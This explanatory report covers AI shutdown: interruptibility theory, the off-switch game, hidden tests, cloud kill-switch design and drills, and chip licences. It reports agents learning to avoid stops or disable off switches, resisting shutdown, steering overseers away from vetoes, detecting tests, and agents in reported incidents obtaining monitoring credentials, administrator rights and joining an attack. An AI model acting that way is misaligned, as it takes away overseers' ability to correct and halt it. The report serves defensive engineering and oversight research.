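*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can earn a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing for those trips. The interruptions make outdoor work look less rewarding than the designer intended, and the robot may learn to stay indoors. Some agents might also learn to disable the shutdown button.

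Another of their examples shows that an agent can sometimes collect the most reward by avoiding interruption. The agent can repeat an action worth 0.9 forever, or take an action worth 1 that leads to a second state. In that state it can earn 1 again, but operators may force it to take an action worth nothing. Each reward counts half as much as the one before it. Without interruptions, earning 1 every time is worth 2 in total. If operators interrupt at least half of the time in the second state, this total falls to 1.75 or less, while repeating the first action is worth 1.8. The agent therefore never enters the second state and is never interrupted, which would look like improved behaviour to someone counting interruptions.

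*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) reports a similar result with a simulated lunar lander. An emergency stop triggered whenever the lander descended too fast near the ground, and a learning method that only tried to avoid stops taught it to stay away from the ground. The experiment shows that a stop is poor feedback, because it rules out one behaviour without indicating the right one. The lander learned to land when the method also kept it close to an earlier policy (a rule for choosing actions) that contained some knowledge of the task. Because avoiding stops was the training objective, the experiment doesn't show that avoidance would arise as a side effect.

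### Q-learning, Sarsa and a small correction

An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, the policy it learns approaches in the long run the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, during which a separate policy chooses its actions, for example by making it stand still.

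Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, they move the old estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the best available next action a′

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), taking the next action a′ that the agent actually performs

The discount γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two routes bring the same immediate reward. The first leads to a state where the best action is worth 10, but operators force an action worth 0 on half of the visits. The second leads to a state where nobody interrupts and the best action is worth 6.

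Q-learning always uses the 10, even when operators forced the other action. It adds 9 to the first route's reward and 5.4 to the second's, so the agent learns to take the first route. Sarsa uses 10 on half of the visits and 0 on the others, which adds an average of 4.5 to the first route's reward. This is less than the second route's 5.4, so the agent learns to avoid the interruptions by taking the second route.

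Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, changes only the next action used in the target. It draws that action from the agent's own policy, as if nobody had interrupted, instead of using the action the agent performed. The first route's target then returns to about 9, or slightly less while the agent still tries some actions at random.

Q-learning ignores forced actions, but it learns from changes in the world. If the training record shows that the robot chose to carry a box and then found itself indoors without a reward, Q-learning will lower its estimated value of carrying boxes. The record therefore has to show the forced action as the one the robot took. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted episodes instead can also bias learning. For example, if people mostly interrupt risky actions that are about to fail, the remaining episodes make those actions look safe.

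### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, as well as bounded rewards and learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate. They also assume that the designer chose the right reward. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so an agent may still avoid interruptions early in training.

The most awkward assumption for an emergency stop is that the agent must keep trying every action in every state. If operators always interrupt it in some state, it may never learn what its other actions would do there. The theory therefore lets the agent ignore some interruptions, with a probability that shrinks over time. This probability can be set at c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, a probability of failure on demand (PFD)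 only in the SIL 1 band. A smaller c makes the stop more reliable but slows exploration. Ignoring some interruptions is acceptable for routine corrections during training, but not for an emergency stop.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, such as those used to train language models, can easily be made safely interruptible. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots with a backup controller that takes over when a robot leaves a safe region. Treating the controller's actions as if the robot had chosen them biases the training. The paper's correction leaves those actions out of the policy update but still counts the rewards that follow. The robots fell between 21 and about 255 times less often during training than with the standard method.

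However, the corrected method maximizes reward with the takeovers included, so it may still teach a robot to avoid them or to rely on them. It does not provide safe interruptibility in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports that, in a simpler control task, very frequent takeovers destabilized the agent's value estimates and could stop learning altogether.

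### The off-switch game

Under safe interruptibility, an agent learns nothing from being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the human's decision to stop a robot as evidence about what the human wants. The robot tries to serve the human's interests but is unsure what they are. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

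Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect overseer allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the overseer errs either way with probability e, the value of deferring is

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

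Deferring therefore beats acting only if e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their model of human error, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake, so a constant e is a simplification. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

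Inattentive overseers mostly err by allowing actions they should stop. If an overseer stops a share x of good actions and allows a share y of bad ones, deferring to the overseer is worth 8 − 8x − 4y. One overseer in the table misses about 86% of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

| Overseer | Good actions stopped | Bad actions allowed | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
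| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 8.0 |
| Errs equally both ways | 10% | 10% | 6.8 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Inattentive | 0% | 86% | 4.6 |
| Inattentive and sometimes overcautious | 10% | 86% | 3.8 |

Inattention alone cuts the advantage of deferring to the overseer from 4 to about 0.6, so deferring is still better than bypassing. But the loss from waiting for an answer could easily exceed 0.6. Even without that loss, bypassing is better if an overseer this inattentive also stops more than about 7% of good actions. Routine prompts that reduce people's attention therefore also weaken the agent's incentive to defer to them.

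### Wrong beliefs and private information

The robot chooses based on its own beliefs, which may be wrong. If it puts the chance of harm at 2% when the true figure is 20%, it values acting at 9.4 and deferring at 9.8 − 10.2e, so it will bypass any overseer who errs more than about 4% of the time. If it bypasses an overseer who errs 10% of the time, the human gets 4 on average instead of 6.8. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) develops this objection; CIRL is the wider theory to which the game belongs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

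Accurate beliefs may not be enough if the agent and its overseer know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber and colleagues, extends the model to such cases. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes their result as showing that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, an agent may have checked that a database is a spare copy, while the overseer sees only a command to delete it. The overseer reasonably refuses, though the agent would serve the overseer better by going ahead. An agent that has misjudged the database would reason the same way, so operators can't safely let agents override a refusal on these grounds.

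Another assumption of the original game is that the robot learns about the human's wishes only from the overseer's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information may do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and expects to learn nothing from being overruled. A possible override has only disadvantages for such an agent. A goal of promoting human welfare would rule out killing the overseers, but it might not rule out influencing them so that they never use their veto. Clark acknowledges disagreement about how common such agents are.

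In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such arguments establish a catastrophic risk. Staying switched on may help an agent achieve one goal, but the agent may have others, such as respecting human preferences, that count against resisting shutdown. Some language models interfered with their own shutdown in tests by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), but Thorstad considers this evidence too narrow to support conclusions about catastrophic situations.

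### Goals that accept a stop

Other recent work tries to design goals that make an agent accept shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes an agent that already tries to serve human interests, and that building such an agent is an unsolved problem. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts later changes to that goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that a small set of utility functions guarantees that an agent accepts shutdown in an adapted version of the off-switch game with private information.

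*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a human. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Thornley proposes using them to make an agent compare only courses of events of the same length, so that it has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this can reduce performance and that the agent would treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, but leaves open whether they are worth that loss.

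These results are about mathematical models. To rely on them in practice, a developer would have to show that a trained agent has the specified goals, which is hard to establish from its behaviour alone.

### Hidden tests on a copy

Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, object that work on stop buttons focuses on the moment when a system has already gone wrong. Such work does not establish how anyone would know when to press the button or how much damage would happen first. Stopping a system also does not correct what it has learned, so it may go wrong again after a restart. This objection fits OpenAI's experience in July 2026, when the break-in at Hugging Face was over before anyone halted the runs.

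They propose regular hidden tests by an "ethical core", a software layer beneath the AI system's virtual machine that the system can't see or change. At random intervals, the core sets up a simulation that matches the system's current surroundings, copies the system and connects the copy to the simulation. The copy then faces a situation with a clearly right response, while the original continues its work, unaware of the test. If the copy passes, the core shuts down only the copy. If it fails, the core brings any physical machinery to a stable state and then shuts down both the copy and the original.

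One example is a rescue robot that earns credit for each injured person it reports and has learned to injure healthy people. A simulated encounter with a healthy person could reveal this before anyone gets hurt.

Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that the simulation must be realistic enough to escape detection, and that its dilemmas must match those the system will really meet. They compare the risk of detection to the case of Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and reduced their pollution during them. They also acknowledge that harm is hard to judge when it develops slowly or involves several systems. They would prefer to verify a system's principles directly, and propose testing for systems whose inner workings are not fully accessible. A convincing simulation would be especially hard to build for an AI agent on the open internet, because the agent could check it against countless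 websites.

A pass is also weak evidence that an agent behaves well. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of the test situations has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. Frequent tests can cause spurious trips. If the core tests a well-behaved agent every hour and wrongly fails it once in a thousand tests, it will shut the agent down about nine times a year.

Arnold and Scheutz also argue that the core can easily generate a dilemma together with its solution, while the system will find the solution hard to compute, however intelligent it is. They support this claim with an analogy rather than a proof. If the solution is that hard to find, well-behaved systems will often fail the test too, but a deceptive system may only need to recognize that it is being tested and behave cautiously.

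### Why the stop belongs outside the agent

Arnold and Scheutz's design still needs an emergency stop for when a test fails. They put it in the layer beneath the AI system, so it works whatever the system has learned. This placement is useful even without the hidden tests.

An agent's willingness to stop depends on its training, beliefs and goals, which also determine its ordinary behaviour. A fault in any of them could both cause the emergency and make the agent ignore an instruction to stop. Because of this common-cause failure, an instruction to the agent can serve as a routine off switch but not as an independent emergency stop. The emergency stop has to act on something the agent needs but does not control, such as its virtual machine, network connection or power supply. Work on making agents willing to stop is still useful, because an agent that does not resist is less likely to look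 for weaknesses in that separation.

An emergency stop placed outside an agent is not necessarily independent of it. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's own monitoring tool, and an agent with access to the stop's controls could disable them. The agent can also still learn to avoid the stop, because an external shutdown can reduce its reward. Developers should make routine corrections through a separate control and keep drills of the emergency stop out of the agent's training data. They can run the drills on copies of the agent and discard what the copies learn.

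## Designing and drilling a shutdown for AI agents in the cloud

An emergency stop placed outside an AI agent has to take away something the agent needs. In the cloud, an agent needs a running program, credentials, a network connection, a model and a machine, and an operator can try to cut off any of them.

Suppose a company runs 500 agents that pay suppliers and edit customer records. Together they send an average of 1,000 payments an hour, or about 17 a minute. Hidden instructions in a supplier's e-mail lead one agent to pay false invoices, and it passes the instructions on to other agents. Staff notice the payments but don't know how many agents are involved.

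### Five places to stop an agent

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, November 2026) classifies stops by the level at which they act, from hardware to software. Each level has an owner with the technical means to carry out the stop, who may not be the company that built or uses the system. Each level also offers narrow and broad actions, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. The table applies this approach to the 500 agents.

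| Layer | What halts | How fast | What can continue | What the stop shares with normal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | The program that carries out the agent's steps | Within seconds | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs, automatic restarts | The software that starts and schedules agents |
| Credentials | Access to payments and records | At once if every system checks for withdrawn permissions, otherwise when they expire | Tasks already accepted, permissions from other services | The identity service that staff also use to log in |
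| Network | Requests to and from the agent | At the next request | Work on the same machine, traffic by another route | The gateway that carries everyday traffic |
| Model service | The choice of the agent's next step | After the current response | Scripts already running, a backup model | The account that may also serve other products |
| Machines and power | Everything on those machines | Seconds to minutes | Copies on other machines | The cloud provider's management console |

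The most obvious place to start is the agent's process. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes the harness as the software that connects an agent's model to files, accounts and tools. Once the harness stops, the model can no longer use tools through it. But cloud software often restarts programs that end unexpectedly, so the stop must also block restarts. An agent may also have created sub-agents, so the company may have more than 500 agents to stop. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that operators cannot always see these sub-agents.

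Withdrawing credentials stops an agent from using outside systems even if its process keeps running. Agents usually carry tokens, which are digital passes that a service accepts in place of a password. Okta, which sells identity software, says an administrator using its kill switch must manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire or somebody revokes them. According to the industry site NHIMG, staff may have to revoke tokens separately in each cloud service that issues its own. Some systems check permission only when an agent starts, so they would keep accepting payments from an agent that has since lost its permission.

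The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in interim advice on 20 August 2026 that organizations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on agents, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC adds that this may require restricting network access and cutting the link to the model as well as ending the process. It also recommends running the agents, their supporting infrastructure and the model service separately where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Staff can then cut off the model without losing the machines that hold the logs.

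Cutting off the model leaves the harness without instructions for its next step. But if the agent has already started a script that pays 200 invoices in a row, the script can keep running without the model. Some harnesses also switch to a second model provider when the first stops responding, which is useful during an ordinary outage but would let the agent keep working during a shutdown.

Switching off the machines is the bluntest option. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. A cloud customer can't unplug the machines it rents and has to shut them down through the provider's console. Agents that have obtained administrator rights there may be able to start new machines. Some agents obtained such rights on an internal service at OpenAI in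 2026.

None of these stops can recover money already sent. The company can reduce that loss by having the payment service hold each payment for 30 minutes. About 500 payments would then be waiting at any moment, and staff could cancel the false ones. Payments must pass through this service whatever goes wrong inside the agents, just as Knight Capital's orders had to pass through its connections to the exchanges. Edited records need a different remedy, such as saved earlier versions that staff can restore.

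### Permissions that expire unless renewed

A permission that expires unless the company renews it makes the credential layer fail-safe. If the renewal service refuses, crashes or loses its connection, the agents lose access without a further command. The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, and the NCSC wants them to have the shortest workable lifetime. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends expiring credentials so that agents do not run forever.

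A longer permission lifetime slows the shutdown, while a shorter one causes more needless stops. Suppose each agent renews its permission halfway through the lifetime, and the 500 renewals are spread evenly over time. When renewals end, each permission has between half and all of its lifetime left, or three quarters on average. The results below assume that the agents keep paying at the usual rate.

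| Lifetime of a permission | Last agent loses access after | Payments sent after renewals end | Longest renewal outage that stops no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 750 | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 188 | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 63 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 13 | 30 seconds |

A five-minute token lifetime looks reasonable here, provided the renewal service rarely fails for longer than two and a half minutes. In an emergency, staff should still revoke permissions directly and rely on expiry only for tokens they miss.

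Expiry alone does not detect bad behaviour, so a service that renews every permission automatically will also renew those of the agents paying false invoices. The emergency stop therefore has to make the service refuse to renew permissions, and the agents must not be able to issue permissions to themselves or each other.

### A separate path for the stop command

The emergency command should come from an account that exists only for this purpose, over a connection that does not depend on the agents' own systems. Responders also need a way to log in when the company's identity service is down, since they may have to disable part of that service. MintMCP's *Operational controls*, the documentation for a gateway that agents use to reach tools, gives a simple example of separate paths. The kill switch rejects every call through the gateway, but administrators' tools keep working because they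 take a different path.

Sharing equipment between shutdown and normal control is easier to justify for software than for Salem's shutdown breakers. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, recommends a stop that is used in normal operation over one reserved for emergencies. Daily use exposes faults early, and a program does not wear out however many requests it refuses. Waxell has an interest in this view because it sells a system that builds the stop into the environment where agents run, but the point about hidden faults is sound.

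The company can get most of this benefit if routine operation and emergency shutdown share the part that refuses requests, but the emergency command stays separate. The payment service already has to reject expired permissions every day. A dummy agent without a valid permission could test this by attempting a small payment every hour. If a payment went through, staff would know within an hour that refusals had stopped working. The company would still need drills to test the emergency account and the connection that carries the command, which the dummy agent does not cover.

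People also need to be able to tell the two controls apart. If operators use the emergency stop for every software update, colleagues who see the agents halt will assume the cause is maintenance.

| | Routine pause | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Updates, maintenance, cost control | Agents act outside their instructions and staff cannot quickly correct them |
| Command path | The normal scheduling software | A separate account and connection |
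| Work in progress | Agents finish their current task | Payments and edits stop at once |
| Who may use it | The team that runs the agents | Any trained person on call, acting alone |
| Return to work | One command | Checks, a second person's approval and a restart in stages |

### Immediate halt or orderly wind-down

An immediate halt can leave a task half done. Suppose an agent sends a payment and marks the invoice as paid one second later. If the stop comes between the two steps, the restarted agent may see the invoice still marked unpaid and pay it again. At 1,000 payments an hour, about one stop in four would interrupt at least one payment between these steps. The company can prevent most double payments by giving each payment a unique number and having the payment service reject a number it has already processed.

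An orderly wind-down lets agents finish such steps, but it relies on the software that may have failed. Workato's *Stop an on-prem agent* describes one for a conventional program that connects a company's network to a cloud service. The program completes pending requests and then shuts down, with a default limit of 30 seconds. In that time, the 500 agents would send about eight more payments.

The company can combine the two by immediately refusing all new payments and edits, giving the agents 30 seconds to save their work, then ending their processes whether or not they have finished. Machines with a category 1 stop also keep some power while they brake. Here the dangerous function stops first, so an agent that fails to shut down can run for another 30 seconds but cannot make new payments or edits. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, advises customers to decide what a soft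 and a hard stop mean for each critical agent before they need one.

### Who may trigger the stop

The NCSC said in earlier guidance, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, that organizations should decide who can stop an agent before they deploy it. The advice, which New Business also carries, adds that the people responsible should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Vermeer argues that companies have little reason to use a kill switch, even when building one is trivial, because a shutdown would lose them money and weaken their competitive position. An employee who expects blame for a needless stop also has little reason to intervene.

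Requiring two people to approve a stop would make misuse harder but the stop less reliable. If each of two people on call independently fails to answer one alert in 20, a stop that needs both will fail for lack of an answer on almost 10% of alerts, compared with 0.25% if either can act alone. One person should therefore be enough to stop the agents, but restarting them is less urgent and can require two.

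Feldgoise and colleagues list questions to answer before anyone orders a shutdown: where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive action is that will halt it, who controls that action and how others can reach them, and how anyone will verify the result. These questions suit an official who must choose between many companies and systems. But an operator who searches for the least disruptive action while agents send 17 payments a minute loses the time that ISO's rule for emergency stop buttons is meant to save.

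The company can answer most of the questions in advance. It could divide the 500 agents into ten groups of 50, each with its own identity and limits, and list the owner and telephone number for every layer. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends a similar inventory and grouping. The written rule could then be to stop one group if all the suspicious payments come from it, and to stop all 500 agents if the payments come from more than one group or if nobody can tell where they come from within two minutes. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, these agents could send 500 payments before staff had to pause them.

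### Evidence and restart

Shutting down a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the only record of what an agent was doing. If the machine is cut off from the network and has no valid credentials, staff can usually copy its memory and disks before switching it off. If the agents still have access, stopping them matters more than preserving evidence.

The company should protect its logs before an emergency. The six agencies advise isolating agents so that they can't write to the logs, and the NCSC recommends making logs unchangeable where possible. MuleSoft says its product records each stop in a hash-chained log, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. Altering an entry breaks the chain and reveals the tampering, but the chain can't restore deleted data, so the company should also keep a copy of the log elsewhere.

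The same vendor promises that a single command returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop. People will stop an agent sooner if they can undo a mistaken stop in seconds rather than over a weekend. But for the agents in the example, that state includes the hidden instructions from the e-mail, so they could start paying false invoices again. After an emergency, the company should load a version it knows is sound, issue new credentials and clear the agents' stored messages.

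AgentValet's *Suspend account* describes the opposite choice. The product deliberately has no button for reactivating every agent, so customers check each agent and restore them one at a time. At three minutes per check, 500 agents would take 25 hours. A company could instead restart five agents first, then 50, then the rest, pausing after each stage to look for new false payments. Before the first stage, somebody should close the route by which the instructions arrived, compare payments with invoices and confirm that the emergency stop is ready to use again.

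### A stand-down drill

Homeland Security News Wire describes a stand-down drill, which tests whether an agent told to stop can still reach any system and whether it is still doing anything. It argues that organizations should give agents no access to systems until they pass this drill. An agent's reply that it has stopped is weak evidence, since the harness may still be able to use its tools.

The drill has to include agents working together. According to METR, in OpenAI's July 2026 incident about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The company in the example could test for this by stopping one group of 50 agents and checking whether the other 450 pick up its unfinished payments. Ordinary scheduling software may reassign the work automatically, even if no agent tries to evade the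 stop. The company would then run a full drill that stops all 500 agents.

A drill leader starts the exercise without warning the people on call, by triggering the usual alert and having some agents send test payments to an account the company controls. The bank and one senior manager should know in advance, so that the drill doesn't turn into an incident. The NCSC suggests running experiments with agents during office hours first, then at night and on weekends once the controls have proved effective. Drills can follow the same order, but night drills matter most because fewer people are available to respond.

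| Measure | How to establish it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the command | Compare the time of the alert with the time an operator triggers the stop | Within the limit the company has set, such as 5 minutes |
| Time to last action | Find the last payment or edit in the logs of the payment service and database | Within 60 seconds of the command |
| Agents still active | Compare the register of agents with running programs, model requests and network traffic | None, including sub-agents |
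| Leftover access | Try all the old credentials from a separate machine | Every system refuses them |
| Restoration | Have the agents complete a test task, then confirm that the stop is ready again | A second person confirms both |

The company should measure the time to last action using records from the systems that receive the agents' requests. An agent's own log ends when its process does, but a payment it queued may go out later. The company should also count stopping 499 of 500 agents as a failure. The remaining agent may be the one that matters, and it is easy to overlook, like OpenAI's last checkpoint.

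MuleSoft recommends rehearsing first on an agent outside live operation, so that the first real stop is not also the first attempt. This is sensible, but a test system may have the correct settings when the live one does not. As with the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, some drills should run the entire live sequence, and others should disable one layer to see whether the remaining layers work without it.

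The six agencies also recommend regularly assessing whether agents can get around safeguards. For some drills, testers could use an isolated copy of the company's systems and instruct a few agents to keep working after the stop, using any access they can find. This would test how well the stop is separated from the agents, which a drill with cooperative agents hardly tests.

### What thirty clean drills show

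Even a long run of successful drills supports only a modest claim about reliability. If the stop fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 clean drills, 3/n gives 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%. A stop that fails more often than that would probably have failed at least once by now. The 10% is an upper bound, so the actual failure rate in emergencies could be far lower.

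| Clean drills in a row | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure | Years needed with monthly drills |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 |

Thirty drills without a failure are barely enough to show that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 10%, the upper limit of the SIL 1 band. Showing a PFD below 1% would take about 25 years of monthly drills without a failure. If one of 30 drills fails, the upper bound on the PFD rises to about 15%.

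The calculation requires independent drills under the same conditions. Stopping 500 agents with one command counts as one drill of the command path, because a broken connection would affect all of them. If the company replaces its gateway after 20 drills, the earlier results provide little evidence about the new one. Cloud systems often change in this way, so drills alone can't establish high reliability. The company also needs to test each part separately and analyze what the layers share.

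Drills test only the kinds of failure they can provoke. Thirty successful drills during office hours with obedient agents provide almost no evidence that a shutdown would work at three in the morning on agents that have stolen an administrator's password.

### Commercial kill switches

Several companies now sell tools for stopping AI agents. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes MuleSoft's claim that the stop order "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". According to MuleSoft's announcement, a stopped agent cannot get through any model proxy, a checkpoint between agents and the AI models they use.

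MuleSoft's product documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, explains that the kill switch blocks an agent only at model proxies where the customer has applied the kill switch policy, and that the feature works only on gateways the customer manages itself. The customer must also enter the same rule for identifying agents in the detection and blocking settings. If the two rules differ, the detector can flag an agent under one identity while the switch tries to block another. Operators might not notice the mismatch until an emergency, so a drill should test the switch on an agent that the detector has flagged.

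Neither Okta nor MuleSoft stops an agent automatically in the versions they describe. Okta's customers have to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for responding by hand, and automatic triggers are only planned. MuleSoft's detector flags suspicious behaviour, and a person reviews it before quarantining the agent. Relying on a person avoids many needless stops, but how quickly an agent is halted depends on how soon somebody looks at the alert.

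CrowdStrike, a security company, announced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the company claims that the switch ends an agent where it runs, prevents it from restarting and cuts its access to the corporate network. That would cover two layers and the problem of automatic restarts. The wider product keeps an inventory of agents on Windows and macOS machines, and CrowdStrike says its protection extends to the cloud. A customer whose agents run on rented Linux servers should check that both the inventory and the kill switch cover those agents.

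These are the vendors' accounts of their own products. A useful independent test would measure the time from the stop command to the agent's last action, try to evade the stop, and look for leftover access in systems the product does not control. Buyers should ask for such results and, if a vendor has none, run the drill themselves before relying on the product.

Detection is a separate weakness. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A fast stop would not have helped against the 20 it always missed. The attacks were designed for the test, so the detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour may differ.

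### Chips that need a renewed licence

Some researchers want to build a shutdown mechanism into the chips that run AI models. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that work only with a valid "operating license", according to Axios. One version adds a small processor that holds a cryptographic certificate, which a regulator might have to renew periodically, according to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*. The regulator could stop the chips by withholding or revoking the certificate. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists kill switches for chips among possible controls at data centres.

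This applies the expiring permission to hardware, with the same trade-off. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute. That would allow a very fast stop. But a service that works 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year, and any interruption longer than a minute would halt every chip that depends on it. Chips with month-long licences would keep running through such interruptions, but a system would also run for 15 days on average after the regulator decided not to renew its licence. Long licences can control who uses chips, but an emergency stop needs short licences or a way to revoke them early.

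In an article carried by CNAS (2024), Tim Fist of CNAS defended hardware controls by pointing out that verification technology was essential to nuclear treaties. That precedent supports monitoring better than it supports a kill switch, because verification lets countries check whether others are keeping an agreement, whereas a licence would let one authority shut down somebody else's computers.

The main objection in the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) is that the US government could close users' computing clusters. The paper argues that users at home and abroad would fear this and that American chipmakers would become less competitive. It adds that US policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government tried the same with products used in the United States. Sharing control between several countries might ease users' fear, but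 those countries would have to agree quickly in an emergency.

CNAS says versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also says countries would have to coordinate to put the technology in all cutting-edge chips. Chips already in use without it would keep running. For the company with 500 agents, a chip licence would add little, because the same chips may serve thousands of other customers and the company can stop its own agents at other layers.

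### Needless stops, hostile stops and public models

A shutdown can itself cause harm when other services depend on the agents. If the 500 agents also paid hospital suppliers or released customers' refunds, a false alarm would delay those payments. If an automatic monitor wrongly flagged an agent once in every 10,000 hours of operation, 500 agents working around the clock would trigger an average of 1.2 false alarms a day. Stopping all 500 each time would interrupt the company's payment system more than once a day, while the company would hardly notice if each alarm stopped only one agent.

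A monitor could automatically stop each agent it flags and halt all 500 only if it flags three within ten minutes. False alarms would trigger the wider stop less than once in 60 years if they were independent, but an unusual batch of legitimate invoices could make many agents look suspicious at once. A person should still be able to stop all the agents without waiting for three alarms.

An attacker who obtains the emergency account can also halt the company's payments at any time, or threaten to. HotHardware raises the same worry about a central licensing service for chips, which would be a tempting target for hackers. Attackers gain more from a single control that can shut down more systems. The company can limit the damage by giving the emergency account no power to restart agents, change their instructions or read records. Every use should immediately alert several people, and physical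 security keys would make the account harder to steal.

These precautions make the stop harder to use, and some make it less reliable. If the only security key is in a locked office, the person on call at home cannot use the stop. It would be better to give two people a key each, and drills should include getting the key out and using it.

Shutdown is most limited when a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. If its agents use such a model, the company can stop its own copies at any of the five layers, perhaps more easily than with an outside provider, because it may run the model service itself. But it cannot control copies elsewhere. An agent that had escaped to another machine could download the weights without having to steal them.

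A chip licence could in principle stop some of these copies, but only on chips that have the mechanism. The regulator would also have to know which chips were running the model, or else stop many others too. Vermeer calls stopping AI on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do", though he thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security advises companies to control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's. The company with the 500 agents can therefore build and test a stop for its own payments, but its suppliers and its bank still need protection against agents that nobody in the company can switch off.

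## Bills and laws that require an AI shutdown capability

A company that builds a way to shut down its own AI agents cannot make other developers do the same. In 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London proposed legally requiring a working shutdown mechanism or letting a minister order a shutdown. The European Union had already passed a rule on stop buttons for some AI systems, but it did not yet apply.

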